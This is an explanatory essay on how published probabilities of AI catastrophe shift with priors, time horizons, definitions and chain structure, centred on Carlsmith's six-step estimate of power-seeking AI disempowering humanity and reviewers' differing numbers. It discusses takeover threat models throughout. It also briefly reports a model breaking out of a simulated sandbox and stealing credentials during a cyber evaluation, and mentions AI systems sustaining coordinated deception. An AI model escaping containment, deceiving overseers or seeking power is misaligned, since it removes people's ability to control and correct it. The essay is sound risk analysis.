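# How sensitive published estimates of AI catastrophe are to priors and model structure

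## What are these estimates, and what could make them move?

A catastrophe estimate, commonly called p(doom), is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a defined disaster, either by a given date or at any time. Researchers, company heads and forecasters have published many of these estimates, ranging from 0% to above 99%. The disasters they cover include the death of every human being and a future in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them. There are no past cases from which to calculate the odds, and Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, that no standard method exists for calculating them. Each figure reflects one person's judgement of how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make it act as its developers intend, and how well institutions will respond.

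### The spread, and the questions behind it

These estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, accused the leading AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported this estimate alongside older ones, including one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger was giving a personal view and later said that the risk from today's models remains low, so his estimate concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

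Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, is near the top of the range, with a figure that appears in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, is near the bottom. Two other estimates answer unusually clear questions. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts using an explicit definition, and the highest answers came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* covers only what happens to people if AI systems have already seized power.

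| Who | Probability | Event | By when | What it assumes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% | "doom", undefined | not given | not given | Grey and Segerie |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | nothing stated | Financial Express |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not given | not given | Axios |
| Three Chalmers professors | 60–80% | extinction, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control | before 2050 | nothing stated | Omni |
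| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "doom", undefined | not given | not given | Axios |
| Redwood Research | about 25% | every human dies | within 300 years of a takeover | misaligned AIs have taken over | Redwood Research |

Some of the gap between these rows comes from differences in the questions asked. Hubinger's figure covers ten years and the Chalmers figure about twenty-three. A steady risk of 1% a year adds up to just under 10% over the shorter period and about 21% over the longer one, so people who agree on the annual risk can still give different figures. The Swedish question also counts outcomes in which people survive. Neither difference plausibly turns "over 10%" into 60–80%, unless Hubinger meant far more than 10%, so a real disagreement probably remains.

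The second-to-last column matters as much. Amodei and Redwood Research both give 25%, but the two figures are barely comparable because Redwood Research's leaves out how likely a takeover is. Similarly, someone who gives a 30% chance of catastrophe if advanced AI exists by 2050, and a 50% chance that anyone builds it by then, can honestly report either 30% or 15%. (The 15% leaves out any catastrophe from weaker systems.) Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart of such figures, carries a warning that the estimates differ in conditional framing, time horizon and definition of doom.

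Even one person can give two different estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is usually quoted at 10–20%, which Axios reports as his figure for human extinction. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* includes a 2024 quote in which he puts the existential threat at "more than 50 percent", and presents this as his personal estimate. The two figures may refer to different events, or one may be his own impression and the other a figure that allows for what other people think. Hinton has also told CNN that anyone who offers such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

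### Extinction, disempowerment, catastrophe

Extinction means that every human dies. Redwood Research's definition adds that the deaths must result from an AI takeover and be complete within 300 years of it, and it does not count people who agree to have their minds copied into a computer as dead. Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose for good the ability to steer their own future, even if they survive and live comfortably. Existential catastrophe covers both, along with any similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Grey and Segerie include a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. They use "catastrophic" for an event that affects roughly 10% of the world's population but from which the world can recover, such as the Black Death or the 1918 influenza. Most of the argument over p(doom) concerns existential catastrophe, though people often don't specify which kind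 they mean.

Estimates can differ several-fold depending on which of these events they cover. Redwood Research expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AIs (systems that go badly against their developers' intentions) take power, but puts the chance of full extinction in that case at only about 25%. It reasons that keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI in full control would eventually have, so even a very slight wish to do so might be enough. Someone who shares this view and puts the chance of takeover at 40% would report a 40% chance of existential catastrophe if they count every takeover as one, but a 10% chance of extinction by that route.

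The choice of event also affects the starting probability, before anyone considers evidence about particular AI systems. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) derived starting probabilities from sets of events that an AI takeover or an AI-caused extinction might resemble. The expected degree of AI control over the world came out far higher than the probability of extinction, and he places existential risk somewhere between them. He calls the exercise rough and does not present its results as final.

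### Steps that multiply, routes that add

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The rule extends to any number of steps, as long as each probability is estimated assuming all the earlier steps have happened. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace engineers' use of this method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke the failure of a nuclear plant into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. They add that the method suits machines whose ways of failing engineers can list in advance, and general-purpose AI does not fit that description well. The best-known chain about AI catastrophe, by the philosopher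 Joe Carlsmith, has six steps.

Redwood Research offers a shorter one. It estimates the chance that a small motive to spare humans exists and is enough to save them from the AIs' industrial expansion if AIs take over. The post gives about an 85% chance that the motive exists and about a 20% chance that it falls short for some other reason, such as several AIs competing too hard to spare anyone. The result is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly 70%.

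One reader, commenting under the post, accepts the flow of the argument but puts the probability of the motive at 10–15% at most. With that figure, the post's formula gives 8–12% instead of 70%. The reader's main reason is that the estimate assumes a takeover has happened. If developers had managed to instil real care for humans, a takeover would probably not have happened, so a takeover is itself a sign that they failed. This objection would not apply to an estimate of how likely AIs in general are to care about people.

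To estimate the chance of an outcome, we add the probabilities of separate routes to it and multiply the probabilities of the steps along each route. Redwood Research puts the chance of extinction at 15% through industrial expansion, 4% through AIs that want to kill people, and 5% through the violence of the takeover if expansion has not already caused extinction. If these routes don't overlap, the total is about 23%, close to the post's overall 25%. Adding another route raises the total, and adding another necessary step lowers it unless the earlier numbers already allowed for that step.

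### Prior odds and evidence

Odds restate a probability p as the ratio p/(1 − p), so that 10% becomes 1 to 9 and 50% becomes 1 to 1. In this form Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in, is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds someone gives a claim before considering a specified body of evidence, and posterior odds are the odds they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

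A water company knows that one in ten of its old pipes leaks. An engineer holds a listening device to one of them and hears a hiss. The device picks up a hiss on 80% of leaking pipes and 8% of intact ones, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The hiss therefore raises the odds of a leak from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of 53%. In a newer district, where one pipe in a hundred leaks, the same hiss raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of only 9%.

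Suppose a colleague thinks passing traffic makes the device hiss on 40% of sound pipes. Her likelihood ratio is then 2, so she puts the probability that the old pipe is leaking at 18% instead of 53%, even though she and the first engineer had the same prior and heard the same hiss.

Two people can also reach nearly the same answer for different reasons. Someone who starts at 1% and trusts the device ends at 9%, while someone who starts at 10% and thinks the device is worthless (a likelihood ratio of 1) stays at 10%. A second independent hiss would raise the first person's estimate to about 50% and leave the second's at 10%.

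Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. On the log-odds scale, the hiss adds the same amount to every engineer's starting point if they agree on its likelihood ratio, even though it raises the probability by 43 percentage points in the old district and 8 in the new one. The scale also separates estimates that look almost the same as percentages. Axios gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%, and Grey and Segerie give it as 99.9%. In odds, these are 9,999 to 1 and 999 to 1, a tenfold difference, as large as the effect of the hiss.

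### Five ways to move an estimate

1. A forecaster can start from a different prior, as in the two pipe districts. What counts as the prior depends on which evidence the forecaster has set aside to count later.
2. Two forecasters can read the same evidence differently. Financial Express reports that a model broke out of a simulated sandbox and stole credentials during a cyber evaluation. One person may think this much likelier in a world heading for catastrophe, and another may put it down to how the testers had trained the model.
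3. Someone can keep a model as it stands and change the numbers in it, as Redwood Research's commenter did. Doubt of this kind is parameter uncertainty.
4. Someone can change the model itself, by adding a route, splitting a step or letting one step depend on another. Doubt about the right form is structural uncertainty.
5. The question can change: another event, another date, a condition added or dropped. The number moves and nobody has changed their mind about the world.

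These overlap in practice. The 85% in the Redwood Research chain is an input to a model, but it also combines somebody's prior with their reading of the evidence. A person who changes it may be doing any of the first three things, and you can't tell which from the new number alone.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or form to see how far its output moves. The simplest version changes one input at a time. For example, a made-up chain of three steps with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30% gives an overall probability of 6%. Suppose the modeller would also accept 20% to 80% for the first step, 10% to 70% for the second and 10% to 50% for the third. Moving each step across its range while holding the others fixed gives results between 1.5% and 10.5%. The second step affects the result most, and the model looks fairly steady in this test.

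The chain yields 0.2% with every step at its low end and 28% with every step at its high end. How much weight those extremes deserve depends on whether the uncertainties in the steps are correlated. Suppose each step is equally likely to take its low, middle or high value. If the three steps are independent, all are high in one case in 27, and the average result is still 6%. If one underlying belief, such as that AI is very hard to control, sets all three, they are all high in a third of cases and the average result nearly doubles to 11.4%, even though each step's own average is unchanged.

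Modellers usually do this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each input at random from its range thousands of times and collects the results. Jackson and colleagues describe its use in cybersecurity, where some simpler models treat the inputs as independent or nearly so. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another, with probabilities attached, can represent the dependence, but they require experts to supply many more numbers.

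Neither method tests the structure of the model. If the three-step chain leaves out an independent route with a 5% chance, the total is nearly 11%, and redrawing the three original inputs will not reveal this. The modeller has to build a second model and compare the two. This matters for AI because, as Jackson and colleagues observe, people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values that go into them. The wording of the question is not part of the model, and the only way to test its effect is to ask people again in different words.

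### What coherence leaves open

Probabilities are coherent when they obey the rules of probability. Philosophers often defend coherence by showing that a person whose probabilities are incoherent can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. It is incoherent to give 10% to extinction and 5% to existential catastrophe, because extinction is a kind of existential catastrophe. It is also incoherent to combine a 40% chance of takeover, a 25% chance of extinction given takeover and a 3% chance of extinction overall, because the first two imply an overall chance of at least 10%. Someone with those three estimates could make them coherent by lowering the 40%, lowering the 25% or raising the 3%, and the rules of probability give no reason to prefer one of these changes.

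The rules of probability don't determine where to start either. The engineers who began at odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 99 were both coherent, though one had eleven times the odds of the other. That factor stays at eleven after the hiss and after every further piece of evidence whose likelihood ratio they agree on. With enough evidence, their probabilities still end up close together. After four independent hisses they are 99.9% and 99.0%, a difference too small to matter to a repair crew. Engineers can get this much evidence because they can listen again, and they can dig up a pipe to check the device. Evidence about AI catastrophe is mostly indirect, its likelihood ratios are disputed, and nobody can check the answer beforehand, so the starting points can keep affecting the final estimates for a long time.

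Under Bayes' rule, evidence can move any starting probability except one at the end of the scale. Grey and Segerie list the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%. Taken literally, that means odds of zero, which stay zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them. He more likely means a very small number, which evidence could move. Raising one in a million to even odds takes a combined likelihood ratio of about a million, which six independent hisses would supply in the pipe example. One in a hundred thousand would take five.

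## How far does a six-step estimate move when its steps change?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, who then worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated a chance of about 5% that by 2070 people will lose control of AI systems that then take power from humanity and keep it. He left out other routes to disaster, such as a dictator using obedient AI.

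Carlsmith gave each of his six steps a conditional probability. He said the numbers should be held "very lightly" and offered them mainly so that people could say where they disagreed. That makes his estimate well suited to sensitivity analysis.

### The six steps

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would let them do.

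1. Feasibility, 65%. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. Carlsmith relied on his own forecast of AI progress, on expert opinion and on earlier Open Philanthropy studies. One of those, by Ajeya Cotra, gave at least 65% to "transformative" AI by the same date.
2. Incentives, 80%. People have strong reasons to build such systems, because planning and strategic awareness would help with many tasks. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools do the work instead.
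3. Alignment difficulty, 40%. Systems that would seek power against their developers' wishes are much easier to build than systems that wouldn't, and they still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith expected developers to struggle to control what a trained system wants. But they may only need to prevent power-seeking in the situations the system actually meets, testing should expose many problems, and he noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress.
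4. Damage, 65%. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected less careful developers to go ahead despite the danger and put pressure on the rest. He also thought smaller failures might come first and prompt a response.
5. Disempowerment, 40%. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Things would already look dire by then, in his view, but a trillion dollars of damage is still a long way from a total loss of control.
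6. Catastrophe, 95%. Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith said he hadn't thought about this step very much.

The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or 5.1%. He would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six steps. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

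### Carlsmith's own tests and revisions

Carlsmith reran the multiplication with low-end and high-end numbers for the steps and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day. He saw this instability as another reason not to put much weight on the numbers, and added that the upward variation might be especially worrying.

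Fairly modest changes at each step are enough to produce his fortyfold range. If all six steps had the same probability, a total of 1% would need 46% at each step, 5.1% would need 61% and 40% would need 86%. Someone who thinks each step is a bit less likely than not would end up near the bottom of the range, and someone who thinks each step is quite likely would end up near the top.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no new numbers for the steps, so the note doesn't show which of them had changed. Making the feasibility step certain would raise the total only to 7.9%, or 9.9% with his allowance of two points for other scenarios. If he kept the same chain and the same allowance, he must have become more pessimistic about something besides how soon the technology will arrive.

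His latest published figure is vaguer still. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That is consistent with the 2022 note and with almost any higher number. He was about to join Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, and he wrote that working through the most promising plan he knew of for building superintelligence safely had made him more pessimistic. But the change from 5% to "double-digit" doesn't measure how far his estimate moved, because the post has no end date or steps and its wording isn't limited to AI systems seizing power.

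### Changing one step, then all of them

The table shows how Carlsmith's total changes when one of his numbers changes and the other five stay the same. Raising the catastrophe step by ten points would put it above 100%, so its "higher" value is 99%.

| Step | Carlsmith's number | Total if ten points lower | Total if ten points higher | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
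| Incentives | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| Damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Changing any one step by ten percentage points leaves the total between 3.9% and 6.4%. The steps with the lowest starting probabilities affect the total most, because ten points is a quarter of 40% but only an eighth of 80%, and they also have the most room to rise.

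Changing every step together has a much larger effect. If the first five all fall by ten points and the last falls to 85%, the total is 1.6%. If the first five all rise by ten points and the last rises to 99%, it is 12.5%. That is nearly an eightfold range from adjustments that most people would struggle to defend or attack in an argument. (Who can say whether an incentive is 80% or 90% likely to be strong?)

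To get from Carlsmith's 5% to 50% using his chain of steps, a person must be more pessimistic than he is on at least four of the six. Raising alignment difficulty and disempowerment to 100% gives a total of 32%. Raising a third step to 100% gives at most 49%, and no other combination of three steps gives a higher total.

### What shorter timelines can and cannot do

Of the six steps, feasibility most obviously looks different in 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay the development of superintelligence until 2040. The researchers think people can slow it down but can't prevent it. Even 2040 is thirty years before 2070, and superintelligence is a higher bar than an APS system. This is a policy proposal from a group known for expecting rapid progress, and other forecasters expect slower progress. But someone who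 accepts the group's view should put the feasibility step at 95% or more.

If the step for arrival dates is set to 95% and Carlsmith's other numbers stay the same, his total is 7.5%. Even at 100%, the total is 7.9%, so shorter timelines alone cannot explain estimates of 50%.

Longer timelines can change the total far more, because the probability of the timelines step can fall towards zero. The philosopher David Wallace, who reviewed the report, put it at 10%. Replacing Carlsmith's 65% with that figure would lower his total to 0.8%.

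An early date might matter more than this suggests, for two reasons. Carlsmith's fairly hopeful view of alignment rested partly on having fifty years to work on it, so someone who expects APS systems by 2030 loses most of that reason for hope. Early arrival also leaves more years before 2070 in which the damage and the loss of control could happen. If the feasibility step goes to 95% and these considerations add ten percentage points each to alignment difficulty, damage and disempowerment, the total becomes 13.5%. Most of that increase comes from the later steps, and those changes need their own argument, because early arrival also leaves more years for putting things right and means we can learn more about the dangerous systems from today's.

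The first step's probability also depends on how capable a system must be to count. A panel of superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on short-range forecasting questions, put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 80%. When the same project asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work, the answer for the same date was 40%. These answers are compatible because the thresholds differ. Carlsmith deliberately set his threshold low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening, so anyone replacing "APS" with "AGI" in the first step would have to raise some of the later numbers to match.

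### What the reviewers put in

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review a draft of the report and give their own estimates. Carlsmith published the responses in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* in December 2021 and added more over the next two years. The reviewers include four philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and Wallace) and several people who work or have worked on AI safety or policy (Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares). In October 2023 he added results from 21 superforecasters who had answered much the same questions for the forecasting company Good Judgment.

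In the table below, the "product" column gives each person's six numbers multiplied together, and the "stated" column gives the overall probability that person reported.

| Who | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three steps together | – | – | 77% | over 77% |
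| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 1.7% | 2% |
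| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Most of the reviewers gave these numbers before ChatGPT existed, and some have surely changed their minds since. The numbers are still the best record of how different people fill in the same model.

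Most of the stated totals match the product of their steps. Kokotajlo's is 1.5 times the figure his steps imply. The superforecasters' stated 1% is five times their product, partly because each number is a separate median, and the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the next. Soares declined the six-step form and gave three numbers instead, with none for incentives. He and Kokotajlo both objected that multiplying many steps biases the answer downwards.

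The feasibility estimates predict the totals poorly. An anonymous software engineer, who is not in the table, gave that step 90%, higher than anyone in it, but reached a total of only 2%. Thorstad gave it 75%, nearly the same as Kokotajlo, but their totals differ by a factor of about two million.

If everyone had accepted 95% for feasibility and kept their other numbers, most of the spread would remain. Kokotajlo's product would rise to 54% and Lifland's to 44%, while Garfinkel's would be 1.3% and Aschenbrenner's 2%. Wallace's total would change most, from 1.7% to 16%, above Levinstein, Nanda and Carlsmith. His low figure comes almost entirely from expecting APS systems to take a long time. He also suspected that people won't learn how to build such systems without learning a good deal about how their goals work, so if the systems arrived early and poorly understood, he would have reason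 to raise his 30% for alignment difficulty too.

### Which steps carry the gap

The ratio between two people's totals is the product of the ratios between their estimates at the six steps. The logarithms of those six ratios add up to the logarithm of the total ratio, so each step accounts for a share of the gap. If two totals differ tenfold because of a twofold difference at one step and a fivefold difference at another, the shares are 30% and 70%.

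The next table compares Lifland's step probabilities, which multiply to 30%, with three much lower sets. A factor of 4 means his probability for the step is four times the other set's.

| Step | Lifland and Aschenbrenner | Lifland and Garfinkel | Lifland and the superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 2.6 (24%) | 2.2 (18%) | 0.8 (−4%) |
| Incentives | 1.1 (3%) | 1.1 (3%) | 1.0 (0%) |
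| Alignment difficulty | 1.9 (16%) | 5.0 (37%) | 1.3 (5%) |
| Damage | 1.4 (8%) | 1.8 (14%) | 3.6 (26%) |
| Disempowerment | 4.0 (34%) | 2.7 (23%) | 16 (56%) |
| Catastrophe | 1.9 (16%) | 1.3 (5%) | 2.4 (17%) |
| Total | 58 | 74 | 144 |

Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel have almost the same total, but they disagree with Lifland mainly at different steps. Aschenbrenner differs most from him on disempowerment. He thought that many competing actors, good cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI would let people correct a misbehaving system fairly easily, unless AI improved itself extremely fast or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for years. Garfinkel differs most from Lifland on alignment difficulty, because he thought it plausible that developers could simply select for systems that don't seek power.

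The same evidence might change Garfinkel's estimate but not Aschenbrenner's. If AI systems turned out to learn power-seeking easily despite training against it, Garfinkel would have to revise his largest disagreement with Lifland, but Aschenbrenner could accept the result and still expect people to contain the damage.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on each of the first three steps, which are that APS systems become feasible, that people have strong incentives to build them, and that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look fine. The combined probability of these steps is 42% for the superforecasters, 21% for Carlsmith and 44% for Lifland. The chance that such a situation then ends in catastrophe, which is the product of the last three steps, is 0.5% for the superforecasters, 25% for Carlsmith and 68% for Lifland. Nearly all of the 144-fold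 gap between Lifland and the superforecasters therefore comes from their estimates of what happens after developers face a serious alignment problem.

The disempowerment step alone accounts for more than half of the gap between the superforecasters' estimate and Lifland's. The superforecasters gave a 5% chance that power-seeking AI which had already done a trillion dollars of damage would permanently disempower humanity, while Lifland gave 80%. He argued in his review that it's easy to underrate how many developers would have to avoid deploying a system that can take over, and that forecasters should ask how likely we are to reach a state where nobody deploys one. On this view, surviving one disaster doesn't help much if another company can cause the next. The superforecasters' number makes more sense if a disaster of that size would provoke a response strong enough to prevent another.

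Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and two steps account for 84% of the gap on the log scale. He put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%, where Carlsmith put both at 40%. His main complaint was that Carlsmith's report needed a better argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find power useful and so tend to seek it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading attempts to prove such a tendency mathematically face five problems. Even if he is right, the failure of a proof leaves open how likely power-seeking is, so a person would need other reasons to put it as low as 0.1%.

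Because the steps are multiplied together, one very small probability keeps the total small, however high the others are. If Thorstad had put alignment difficulty at 10% and changed nothing else, his total would be 0.002%, a hundred times higher but still far below any other in the table. To get near 1%, he would also need to raise his probability of disempowerment.

The split by individual steps is less reliable than the split into halves, because the same belief can affect any of several steps. Suppose a reviewer thinks that society will notice dangerous AI and deal with it. She could lower her estimate for alignment difficulty because developers will fix the problem before deployment, for damage because small failures will serve as warnings (as Carlsmith partly did), or for disempowerment because people will act once the damage is large. Two reviewers who share this belief might apply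 it at different steps and seem to disagree about both. Carlsmith warned that the premises are imprecise enough that people who disagree about one of them may be interpreting it differently.

Some of the gap at the catastrophe step reflects value judgments more than forecasts. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe roughly as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. Whether permanent disempowerment counts as one therefore depends on what the AI systems would do with the world and how good one thinks that would be. Aschenbrenner gave 50% because he expected the systems' values to be only slightly off, and possibly better than ours. If any permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe, the step's probability becomes 100% and everyone's total rises. Carlsmith's goes from 5.1% to 5.4%, Aschenbrenner's from 0.5% to 1%, and the superforecasters'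 product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

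## Does splitting the argument into more steps change the answer?

Splitting the argument into more steps shouldn't change the answer. The probabilities of Carlsmith's last three steps (damage, disempowerment and catastrophe) multiply to 24.7%, so someone with the same views could replace them with a single step at 24.7% and still get a total of 5.1%. The total would also stay the same if he split the argument into twenty steps, because the probability of each step would rise towards 100% as the steps got smaller.

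People who assign probabilities to the steps may not adjust like this. The table shows the total probability if someone gives every step 80%, however many steps there are. The last column shows the probability each step would need to keep the total at the three-step figure.

| Number of steps | Total if every step gets 80% | Needed per step to keep the total at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 80% |
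| 6 | 26% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 11% | 93.5% |

### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent pessimist about AI, calls this kind of error the multiple stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his account. Yudkowsky's main example was the election forecaster Nate Silver. Silver had split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump won, into six "stages of doom". Yudkowsky blames three mistakes: failing to update on the earlier steps, avoiding very high probabilities, and ignoring routes that skip a step.

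To see why updating matters, suppose a drawer holds two trick coins, one with heads on both sides and one with tails on both. Someone takes a coin without looking and tosses it six times. Each toss, considered alone, has a 50% chance of landing heads, and multiplying those six chances gives 1.6%. But the true chance of six heads is 50%, because if the first toss lands heads, the coin has two heads and every later toss will land heads too.

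A milder version of this can still change an estimate a lot. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is dangerous in some general way. If it is, each of six steps is 95% likely, and if it isn't, each is 30% likely. If we ignore the earlier steps, each step has a probability of 62.5%, and six of those multiply to 6%. The correct conditional probabilities rise as the earlier steps come true, from 62.5% to 79%, 89%, 93%, 94% and 95%, and they multiply to 37%.

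Yudkowsky thinks people can know this rule and still update too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen. Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave a possible example in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He argued that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If so, damage on that scale would already make disempowerment likely. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking about revising the disempowerment step to link it more closely to the damage step. Raising its probability from 40% to 80% would double his total to about 10%.

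The table illustrates people's reluctance to give very high probabilities. Assigning 95% to a future event sounds overconfident, so people choose a lower number, and these shortfalls compound when the probabilities for each stage are multiplied together. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

Multiplying the steps of a chain also underestimates the risk if the outcome can happen without one of them. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his estimate a lower bound. He allowed one or two percentage points for takeovers that don't fit his six steps, which is between a sixth and just over a quarter of the combined total. Soares thought such cases deserved more weight, particularly ones where someone deploys a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith replied that he doubted they made up close to half of the risk. If they made up half, the total risk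 would be twice the product of his steps.

### A defence of counting steps

Yudkowsky also used Kaufman as an example. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong with cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) to estimate the chance that it would work for him. Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones. For example, he thought the cost of running a simulated person was unlikely to be the obstacle, because a world that could scan frozen brains would probably have cheap computers. He saw no other route worth adding, because he put the chance of reviving the body itself at under 0.1%. He also wanted cryonics to work, and he had decided beforehand how high the final probability must be for him to sign up.

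He conceded that it's hard to imagine having seen the earlier steps happen, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. His first version also included so many kinds of "other" failure that together they had a 75% chance of ruining the plan.

Kaufman argues more broadly that the method works well elsewhere. Businesses often predict sales by estimating what share of customers will complete each stage of a purchase, and he says they do much better this way than by guessing the final share directly. But a business can usually count how many of the customers who reached the payment page went on to pay, so its figure for that stage is already conditional on the earlier ones, whereas Carlsmith had to imagine his later stages.

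### Carlsmith's three-step version

Soares suspected that the six-step format had largely produced Carlsmith's answer. If people drift towards 50% on each step when they want to look reasonably uncertain, six steps push the total towards 1.6% and three steps push it towards 12.5%. Soares noted that Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two figures, 4.4%.

This is weak evidence, because Carlsmith's numbers for the six steps run from 40% to 95% and he got almost the same total with three. In an appendix, Carlsmith gave these probabilities for a shorter argument:

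1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070: 65%.
2. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy: 35%.
3. The dangerous ones disempower people on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe: 20%.

The product is 4.55%, which he rounds to 5%. The second number is lower than the 40% in his long version because the short version doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems. Without those incentives, he expected fewer dangerous systems to look worth deploying. Together, the two figures imply he would put the step at 15% if the incentives were weak.

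His two versions are slightly inconsistent. Every future that satisfies all six steps also satisfies these three, so the short version's total should be at least the long one's 5.1%, but it is lower. Raising the 20% to 22.6% would fix this. The gap is small enough to be due to rounding each step to the nearest five points, and Carlsmith said that small differences were "in the noise".

Carlsmith also wrote both arguments in positive terms, so that each premise became a way for things to turn out fine. The short version starts with a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible, and both versions give about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But each number is 100% minus the corresponding number in the negative version, so the rewording could not change the result. Soares objected that catastrophe still required every step to hold, so a single failure was enough for survival. Carlsmith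 replied that he had meant the positive wording to address a different problem, which is that people may give low probabilities to whatever claim they read because they think it virtuous to be sceptical.

Carlsmith doubted that the rewritten versions did much to remove bias, partly because he had got used to thinking in terms of his six premises. Someone who already believes the answer is 5% will easily find three numbers that multiply to it. A better test would randomly assign people to the three-step or six-step version before they had settled on a total.

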